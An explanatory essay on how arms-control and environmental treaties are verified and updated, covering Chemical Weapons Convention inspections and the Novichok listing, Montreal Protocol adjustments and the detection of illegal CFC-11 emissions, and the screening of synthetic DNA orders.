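No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

### Inside a civilian plant

A factory that uses 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink is open to routine inspection because it exceeds the ten-tonne threshold for this chemical.

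1. Each year the government declares how much of the chemical the factory made, used, bought and sold, and for what purpose. It also declares the plans for the coming year.
2. On their first visit, inspectors assess the risk and normally draft an agreement on how later inspections will work. The OPCW then chooses dates that the factory cannot predict, up to twice a year, and gives the government at least 48 hours' notice.
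3. Managers brief the team for no more than three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules.
4. The inspectors follow the chemical from the delivery area through the pipes and past the outside of the reaction vessels to storage and waste. They compare the company's records with the declaration, and may interview staff with a government representative present.
5. Factory staff take samples while the inspectors watch. The team analyses them on the spot if it can. Otherwise at least two approved laboratories do so.
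6. The inspection lasts at most 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The team gives the government its preliminary findings in writing before it leaves and completes a confidential report within ten days.

The inspectors check whether the quantities match the declaration, whether anyone has diverted the chemical, and whether the site contains any undeclared Schedule 1 substance. If doubts remain, the OPCW's director-general asks the government to explain, and takes the matter to the 41-member Executive Council if the explanation does not resolve them.

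Inspections of Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals are lighter, with 120 hours' notice to the government and a limit of one day on site. A country receives at most 20 such inspections a year, and fewer if it has under 340 declared sites. At that limit, each site in a country with 1,000 sites would be inspected once every fifty years on average, and would have about an 18% chance of being inspected within a decade (1 − 0.98¹⁰). This is far below the one-half chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the example of two rivals, so the treaty has to rely on other ways of detecting it.

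### Protecting business secrets

An inspector who can trace a chemical through a factory can also learn how the company makes its product. The treaty therefore has a Confidentiality Annex, which requires the OPCW to collect only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to notice that is unrelated to compliance.

Information is confidential if the government concerned labels it so, or if the director-general judges that a leak could harm that state or the treaty. OPCW members have adopted three levels of classification: restricted, protected and highly protected. Staff see only what their work requires. The OPCW stores data, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant itself. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave,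 and their duty not to disclose secrets continues after that.

Other governments learn much less than the inspectors. On request, they get the names and locations of the declared sites and the chemicals involved, but not how much of a Schedule 2 chemical each plant made or could make. For Schedule 3 chemicals, even the declaration gives the quantity only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

Managed access protects secrets during the visit. The inspected side may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. These rules were written for inspections of suspected violations, but they also apply to plants making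 unlisted chemicals and to some other parts of a factory.

The inspected side can restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals and the substances they break down into. This keeps a company's formula secret, but could also conceal a new poison that is not on the lists.

The company bears much of the risk of a leak of its confidential information. If a government alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate, must punish staff who broke the rules, and in serious cases may lift their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission handles disputes involving both a government and the OPCW. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, and the confidentiality annex gives companies no claim of their own. A 1998 US law partly fills this gap by letting firms seek damages from the US government for harm done by inspection teams.

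These confidentiality protections were probably necessary for industry to accept inspectors, but not sufficient. Chemical companies helped to shape the protections by advising the negotiators, and several opened their plants for trial inspections before 1993. They also had other reasons to agree. The treaty has banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since 2000, and the American industry association warned in 1997 that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in sales. Companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. Draft rules for the biological weapons treaty later included similar protections, but American drug companies still opposed routine inspections, and that treaty still has no inspectors.

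### Adding the Novichok agents

An ordinary amendment to the convention needs the votes of a majority of all members, with none against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Changes to the schedules and technical details follow a much simpler procedure. Any member may propose a change, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If no member objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands. An objection sends the matter to the next annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later and binds all members, including those that voted against it.

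The simplified procedure cannot change the main confidentiality rules or the rules for inspecting suspected violations. The negotiators made the lists of chemicals easy to update but kept fixed the promises that companies and governments had relied on when they let inspectors in. In 1999, an early use of the procedure only shortened the notice required for sending tiny medical samples of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

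The first change to the schedules was far more contentious. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived, but a second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed a woman. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records most of the steps that followed.

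| Date | Event | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two families of Novichoks | 226 |
| 14 December 2018 | The director-general issues an evaluation | 285 |
| 14 January 2019 | The council recommends adoption | 316 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 401 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the change | 633 |
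| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 826 |

Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* gives the date of entry into force. Without the objection, the new entries could have taken effect about eight months earlier. Almost eight months also passed before anyone made a formal proposal. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that Guatemala raised the idea in April 2018 and that Russia itself asked the director-general to draft a change, but only a member state can start the process. The OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into Novichoks as early as 2011 and found no information they could verify.

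Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018, with five groups of chemicals. The council rejected it, largely because one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi then objected to the rejection, which put the Russian proposal before the conference too. Russia eventually withdrew the disputed group, and members adopted both proposals together by consensus. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) shows that the Russian list also included carbamates, a different class of nerve agent. Kelle traces these to patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s. The objections delayed the decision, but they gave Russia, which stood accused of the attack, a reason to accept the result.

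The three Western states had tried to stay ahead of chemists by listing whole families of molecules instead of individual ones. Kelle estimates that one family alone covers at least 300 billion possible structures. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was still not on the list. The general purpose criterion made the attack illegal anyway. Listing a substance adds a duty to declare it, inspections of the places that make it, and reference data that help laboratories identify it.

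### A majority gives the OPCW a new task

Until June 2018 the OPCW could establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them (UN News, 2018). A joint investigation with the United Nations had named culprits in Syria, but Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017. Britain and 11 other countries then asked for a special conference of OPCW members (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). On 27 June the conference voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

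SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recorded a vote of 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal won 77% of the votes, well above the two-thirds it needed. But its supporters made up fewer than half of the OPCW's members. Russia objected that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", as quoted in AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018). If the decision was really an amendment, a single vote against it should have stopped it.

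The treaty's wording gives the majority's position good support. The conference may decide any question within the scope of the treaty and must take the measures needed to ensure compliance. Investigators of an alleged attack already had to report anything they found that might identify the origin of the weapons. But the treaty never expressly gives the OPCW the job of assigning blame, and states that ratified it in the 1990s could reasonably have expected to leave that to the Security Council. No court has ruled on the question. The majority gained an investigator that no single state could veto, but the states most likely to be investigated did not accept its authority.

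The main test was Syria, which had joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and had handed over a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. The new investigators found that the Syrian air force had nevertheless carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine in March 2017 and another with chlorine in February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW.

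That was a small penalty for gassing civilians. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights, recommend joint measures by other states, or refer the case to the UN, but it cannot expel a member. In the Security Council, Russia's veto protected Syria. Syria had no government willing to help inspectors find what remained of the programme until after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024.

### Inspections that nobody has requested

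The challenge inspection is, on paper, the treaty's strongest tool. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps partly because success is uncertain. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice, and can then take up to 108 hours after the team lands before letting the inspectors inside. They monitor the exits in the meantime, but may not search people or private cars as they leave. Monitoring may detect a factory removing tonnes of equipment, but is much less likely to detect a laboratory removing a few grams of nerve agent. An inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the suspect. The accusing state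 also has to give reasons for its suspicion, which may expose its spies, and it could face a retaliatory request.

After Salisbury, Britain instead invited the OPCW to take samples on British soil, which needed nobody else's consent. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states questioned Russia about Navalny under a milder procedure, which requires a member to answer within ten days. Russia replied with questions of its own. Kelle wants members to discuss when they would be willing to use the treaty's stronger tools. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but no member has used it in almost thirty years, so a cheat has little reason to expect a request.

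### AI and the limits of the lists

In March 2026 a working group of 15 experts published the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*. Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left the politics to the director-general and the member states.

A poison designed with AI is already illegal as a weapon, but it is difficult to find. The working group notes that future threats "may not be explicitly captured by existing schedules", and that software for designing molecules and planning their production could reduce the time and expertise a poisoner needs. It suggests that the OPCW use similar tools to study chemicals related to known agents and to look for production routes that avoid listed ingredients. The results would help inspectors but would be dangerous if leaked, so the confidentiality rules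 would have to protect information much more harmful than a company's trade secrets.

The group is also concerned about automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely. These require less human skill and could change the signs by which inspectors recognise a weapons programme. For unlisted chemicals, the treaty's declaration thresholds start at 30 tonnes a year, so a small automated laboratory could operate far below them. The experts propose a list of warning signs, such as unusual requests to software that plans chemical syntheses, and want the OPCW to contact companies that offer such software to the public without checking who uses it.

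The OPCW would need new staff for much of this. The working group calls expertise in AI critical and recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers. It also wants a system to convert all past and present declarations into searchable data, with human experts approving each record. Apparently, computers still can't easily use some of the basic information that inspections depend on. Hiring more inspectors would not solve that problem. Governments would also be no more willing to request a challenge inspection if the software improved.

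## How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own rules

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once used in most refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. The original text only required rich countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Its 198 members have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. They did much of this by tightening the treaty's limits through a procedure that can bind even governments that vote against the change.

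CFCs are a civilian product, so only part of this experience carries over to weapons. As with other widespread technologies, many countries and companies could each do harm independently, and each could save money by leaving the cuts to others. But giving up CFCs, or publishing how much it produces, does not make a country easier to invade. The damage from CFCs also builds up over decades, so members who discover a violation after five years can still prevent most of the harm, which is not true of a nuclear bomb or an engineered virus.

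### Amendments and adjustments

Members can change the treaty in two ways. An amendment can add new chemicals or new duties, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment, under Article 2(9), can change the limits and deadlines for chemicals the treaty already lists. It needs no ratification and binds every member that has accepted controls on the chemical.

In November 1992, at a meeting in Copenhagen, members used both methods at once.

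| | Copenhagen adjustments | Copenhagen Amendment | Kigali Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main change | Earlier end to CFCs in rich countries | Controls on HCFCs, which had begun to replace CFCs, and on the pesticide methyl bromide | Controls on HFCs, which had replaced both |
| Adopted | November 1992 | November 1992 | October 2016 |
| In force | September 1993 | June 1994 | January 2019 |
| Who was bound | All members | Members that ratified | Members that ratified |

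The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) sets out the rules for adjustments, which the Copenhagen meeting followed like this:

1. Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years. Before Copenhagen, they reported that ozone was thinning over populated regions even in summer, and that rich countries could manage almost without CFCs between 1995 and 1997.
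2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all members at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. Members "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus". At Copenhagen they succeeded. Rich countries would cut CFCs to a quarter of their 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, four years earlier than previously agreed, with exceptions for essential uses and for supplying developing countries.
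4. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
5. The United Nations notifies all members, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months later. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993.

The whole process took about 16 months, counting from the deadline for sending out the proposals. Adding the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules took almost 20 months.

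The double majority in the fourth step protects both developing countries and the rest. Suppose 150 governments vote, 110 of them from developing countries. An adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the other 40. Even if 100 developing countries voted for it, it would still need those 21. The original rule required the supporters to account for at least half of all consumption, which gave the heaviest users, mostly rich countries, the most power.

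Members have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a lone objector can be outvoted and so has good reason to bargain for an exception.

### Why governments gave up their veto

Governments accepted this partly because an adjustment can change so little. It can alter a percentage, a date, or the figure for how much ozone a substance destroys compared with CFC-11. One adjustment in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* just replaces "0.7" with "0.6" for methyl bromide. A majority cannot use the procedure to ban a new chemical or create an inspectorate.

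The expert panels also make it harder to dismiss a proposal as a rival's commercial scheme. One covers the science of the atmosphere, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its cost. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the scientific panel's reports. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, lists two Americans, one Briton and one Rwandan as chairs of the edition due at the end of 2026. The panels only advise governments, but Article 2(9) ties adjustments to the panels' assessments. The findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI don't feed into any binding procedure.

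The protocol gave poorer countries extra time and money to comply. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled substances per person could delay the controls for ten years, and had until 2010 to give up CFCs. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching, for example when a refrigerator factory needs new equipment. After the fund was created, China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

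That part of the bargain has become less generous. Members agreed on almost $1 billion for 2024–2026, but in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which only $360 million is new money. The technology panel had estimated the need at $1.28–1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). The secretariat considers the package adequate, although it covers 40–54% of that estimate.

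Members stopped importing CFCs from non-member countries in 1990 and later stopped exporting CFCs to them. Companies in those countries could keep making CFCs but had fewer and fewer places to sell them. These trade restrictions also discourage members from leaving after a decision they dislike, although the treaty allows withdrawal on a year's notice.

The procedure still has drawbacks for predictability and consent. A company that had planned to stop using CFCs in 2000 learned in late 1992 that it had just over three years to do so. National parliaments also surrender some control when they ratify a treaty whose limits later meetings can tighten. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the treaty's members on exemptions for methyl bromide, partly because it doubted that Congress could let an international body make American law. Adjustments raise the same concern, although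 the case did not involve one and the treaty expressly makes them binding.

### Adding a new family of gases

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year. They were not on the treaty's lists, so the parties could not use an adjustment to restrict them.

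The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that governments negotiated for seven years before agreeing on the amendment in Kigali on 15 October 2016. Rich countries will cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80%. A smaller group, whose limits start later, in 2028, has until 2047 to cut them by 85%. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, which it did in 2019, but it binds only the states that have ratified it. By October 2026, 175 had done so, leaving 23 members of the Protocol not bound by its limits.

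Ratification was slow for the earlier amendments too. The Ozone Secretariat lists a decision on ratification from every annual meeting between 1992 and 2014. Every member eventually ratified those amendments, and the same may happen with Kigali, because from 2033 members that have ratified it will stop trading HFCs with those that have not. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, so the delay has not prevented progress. The delay also came from asking governments to consent to something new, since they had joined a treaty to protect the ozone layer and had not agreed to let it regulate a cause of climate change.

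### Catching a violation without inspectors

Each year members report how much of every controlled substance they produced, imported and exported. Consumption is then

production + imports − exports

The treaty has no inspectors to check these figures, but anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) lists the secretariat's 2026 budget as $5.9 million, which is less than 2% of the IAEA's regular budget.

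CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, was the protocol's first serious test. Members had reported almost no production since 2006, although old foam still leaked it. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) analysed air from remote sites around the world. They found that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

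CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere, and its concentration was around 230 parts per trillion, so about 230 ÷ 57.5 = 4 parts per trillion broke down each year. The concentration fell by only 1 part per trillion a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 3. One part per trillion across the whole atmosphere weighs roughly 23,000 tonnes, which puts emissions at about 69,000 tonnes a year.

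Montzka and colleagues used a more careful version of this method to estimate CFC-11 emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, up from 54,000 in 2002–2012, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in high-altitude winds could have produced part of the slowdown, and simulations suggested that the true increase might be as little as half that. But winds could not explain everything. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases from eastern Asia. Faster leakage from old foam was improbable, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, so the remaining explanation was new, unreported production.

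Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source of the emissions. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to eastern China to detect individual plumes of pollution. They then used computer models and weather records to work out where each plume had come from. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase, and nobody has located the source of the rest.

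Scientists could not identify the factories, or even the industry, from measurements of the air. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* credits the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times with reports that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. According to idw, a German science news service, China inspected factories and reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants, but found only small amounts of the gas compared with what the air measurements implied.

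Emissions then fell quickly. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated them at 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about 18,000 less than the year before and close to the level before the violation. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the decline since 2014–2017, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. The researchers attribute the drop, which came before the Covid pandemic, to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. But emissions of related chemicals from eastern China had started to fall a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, so some illegal production may have stopped before the discovery became public in May 2018.

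Montzka told CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, that the treaty "appears to have passed" a major test. In the earlier calculation about two rivals, detection deterred cheating only if it came soon enough to remove the gain. Here the illegal producers sold for about five years before anyone raised the alarm, so detection limited the damage more than it deterred the crime. They may have made 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, and much of it is still in the walls of buildings, where it will leak for decades. The violators appear to have been companies, and their government had reason to stop them once foreign scientists published the evidence. This pressure would be much weaker against a government that was itself cheating.

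The treaty's formal response to violations is also mild. A committee of ten governments examines suspected cases and usually recommends helping a country before warning it or taking away its trading rights. In November 2025 the treaty's members could not agree who should hold one of the committee's seats. The dispute lasted until July 2026, when an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok elected Azerbaijan in less than an hour, as UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records.

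Another discrepancy, in emissions of HFC-23, remains unexplained. The gas is a by-product of making another refrigerant, and air measurements imply that 9,600–13,300 tonnes more escape each year than reports and industry estimates account for. The treaty counts each tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to roughly 140–200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In November 2026 members asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery (Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026)).

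### Was ozone an easy case?

Sceptics make a good case that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were cheap and producers were few. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies could also expect to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, worth over a hundred times as much. On those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone, so it had far less temptation to cheat than the two rivals who each do best by arming in secret.

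Still, many of the substitutes were not ready in 1987. Firm deadlines gave companies a reason to develop them, and the technology panel told governments when they could realistically bring the deadlines forward. Some uses remain difficult to replace. Aircraft, for example, still carry halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas that puts out fires, because nobody has found an adequate alternative. The illegal foam makers also show that a substitute large companies can afford may be too expensive for others.

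The objection is stronger for verification. CFC-11 has no natural source, survives for decades and spreads around the globe, so even a hidden factory leaves evidence that foreign scientists can collect without permission. Neither a few grams of nerve agent in a laboratory nor a copied computer file leaves such a trace.

Adjustments also work only where members have already agreed on what to control. The treaty's definition of production excludes chemicals used entirely as feedstock (ingredients for other chemicals). *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of feedstock would escape. The paper projects an escape rate of 3.6% for the rest of the century, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by 6 to 11 years,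 according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Changing the definition would require an amendment, and in November 2025 members postponed even a more modest decision on feedstocks.

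## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The best place to catch misuse of synthetic DNA is the company that makes it, because the DNA leaves no trace in the air for foreign scientists to measure. A researcher enters a genetic sequence on the company's website, and the company builds the molecule chemically and mails it in a tube. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and crops. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) put the world market at about $6 billion in 2026 and count more than 700 suppliers.

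Suppliers sell whole genes, which can be thousands of chemical letters (nucleotides) long, and short single strands called oligonucleotides. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, without a sample of the virus. The result was scientifically unsurprising but changed the political debate, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Making a weapon from synthetic DNA is still difficult. Some researchers argue that the need for practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from written instructions, stops most would-be attackers, and that screening adds little to the checks research institutions already make. Others expect AI to make that skill less scarce.

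Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory print its own DNA. No supplier sees an order, so the machine has to screen the sequence itself or connect to a screening service. The manufacturer can vet the first buyer, but it would have to track the machine for years to know who uses it later.

### How suppliers check an order

Under the US guidance and the industry's own protocol, an order goes through roughly these steps:

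1. The supplier confirms who the customer is and checks the name against lists of sanctioned people and organisations.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known organisms, including regulated pathogens and toxins. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so the software also translates each of the two strands into protein from three starting points, which gives six translations to compare.
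3. If part of the order resembles a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, a specialist reviews it.
4. The specialist accepts the order, rejects it, or asks the customer to explain the research and show that it is legitimate.
5. If doubts remain, the supplier contacts the authorities, which in the United States usually means the FBI. It keeps records for several years so that investigators can trace an order later.

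The specialist's review is the expensive part of screening. Dangerous microbes share many harmless genes with their relatives, so the software raises false alarms. Suppose one order in a million comes from someone with bad intentions, and the software wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. A million orders would then produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most one real one. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. The 2010 US guidance reduced this work by limiting screening to the closest match in the database. Members of the industry consortium had a person look through the whole list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

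Screening also misses some orders. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised orders related to the 1918 influenza virus. The industry consortium called the test misleading because, it said, the suppliers knew the orders were connected to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Zakaria and colleagues describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Even by the consortium's account, suppliers relied heavily on the customer's reputation.

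In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening tools missed them. The team helped develop a software patch, and in a second attempt the tools missed 3% of the malicious orders. Suppliers could install the patch straight away, whereas legislators would have had to vote again to update a list of sequences written into a statute.

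### From Asilomar to federal funding rules

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the risks of joining DNA from different organisms. The year before, several leading researchers had asked their colleagues to suspend the most worrying experiments. The meeting recommended resuming most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. Institutions that broke them risked losing NIH money, but privately funded laboratories could ignore them. The NIH could relax the guidelines without new legislation, and did so several times as evidence of safety accumulated.

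The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the public had almost no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments. After a panel of residents heard the evidence, the council passed an ordinance that made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. The scientists' process had been quicker, but the council's covered more people and gave them more say.

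DNA suppliers also began by regulating themselves. In 2006 a Guardian journalist used an invented company name to order 78 of the 185,000 letters in the smallpox virus's DNA, and the supplier delivered them to a house in London. Suppliers formed associations, partly to prevent a disaster and partly to influence any future law. In November 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol.

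The US government followed in 2010 with voluntary guidance, a form of soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that are not legally binding. Officials had preferred guidance to legislation because they could easily update it as the science advanced, and they promised regular reviews. But nobody is required to update soft law, and the first new version did not appear until 2023. A review that began in 2018 lapsed, and the next one took more than three years. In the meantime the IGSC had updated its protocol twice.

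| US measure | Time from start to publication | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of 2010 | 40 months | Nobody. It advised suppliers of double-stranded DNA |
| Guidance of 2023 | 38 months | Nobody. It also advised users, resellers and makers of benchtop machines |
| Framework of 2024 | 6 months, with a final version 5 months later | Researchers with federal funding |
| Policy of 2026 | 18 months | Researchers with federal funding |

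The 2024 framework was the quickest because President Biden ordered it and Congress did not have to vote. It told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that said they met its standards. From April 2025 those suppliers were to check orders for dangerous DNA sequences 200 letters long, and from October 2026 for sequences of 50 letters. A new president could undo the framework just as easily, and on 5 May 2025, nine days after the first requirements were due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement took 18 months, and Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who did not know which rules applied in the meantime.

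### Paying to screen when rivals do not

Suppose a gene sells for $100, costs $92 to make and costs $4 to screen. A supplier that screens earns $4, while a rival that skips screening earns $8 or can charge less. If better technology halves both the price and the production cost, to $50 and $46, screening still costs $4 because it takes a specialist's time, and the supplier that screens earns nothing. These figures are invented, but DNA prices have fallen steeply, and suppliers told the US government in 2020 that screening was taking up a growing share of their costs.

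An attack with synthetic DNA would damage the whole industry, so a supplier that skips screening still benefits from its rivals' checks. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper screening system with no human analysis. Critics said it would catch less than the methods many companies already used, and the two companies withdrew it within months. Reputation evidently restrains well-known companies. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most suppliers were following the voluntary guidance.

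It restrains obscure suppliers much less. Zakaria and colleagues report that outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of the 700 or more suppliers worldwide, about 10%. The share of synthetic DNA that is screened is probably much higher, because the largest suppliers generally screen their orders. But a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't. Many suppliers that don't screen have no objection to it and work in countries whose governments have never asked for it.

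Companies that already pay for screening therefore have good reason to want a law requiring it. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, argues against leaving screening voluntary in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers, scientists and former officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in *Open Letter* (2026), published by GEN. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

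Big companies would also benefit if compliance cost their small rivals more. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support a mandate but warn that it could entrench the largest suppliers. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues the opposite, that uniform standards help prevent capture. Much depends on what compliance costs a small firm. Two nonprofit projects, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, give away screening software, but a small firm still has to pay somebody to review doubtful orders.

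### The rules in late 2026

The European Union is the most ambitious of the three on paper, but its law is not yet in force.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Policy of November 2026 | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Guidance of October 2024 |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | All sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines | Nobody |
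| Who checks | A federal standards agency tests screening services and suppliers | Member states audit suppliers | Nobody |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of funding and five years' exclusion | 5% of annual worldwide revenue | None |
| Status | Full force in October 2027 | Adoption expected in 2027 | Published, voluntary |

EU ministers agreed in June 2026 on a directive in the same package, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). The screening duties are in the main regulation.

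The new American policy mainly improves verification. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Now they must send every order of 50 or more letters to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and try to get test orders past suppliers and screening services. New benchtop synthesis machines must block any job that an approved service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives the university a strong reason to supervise purchases.

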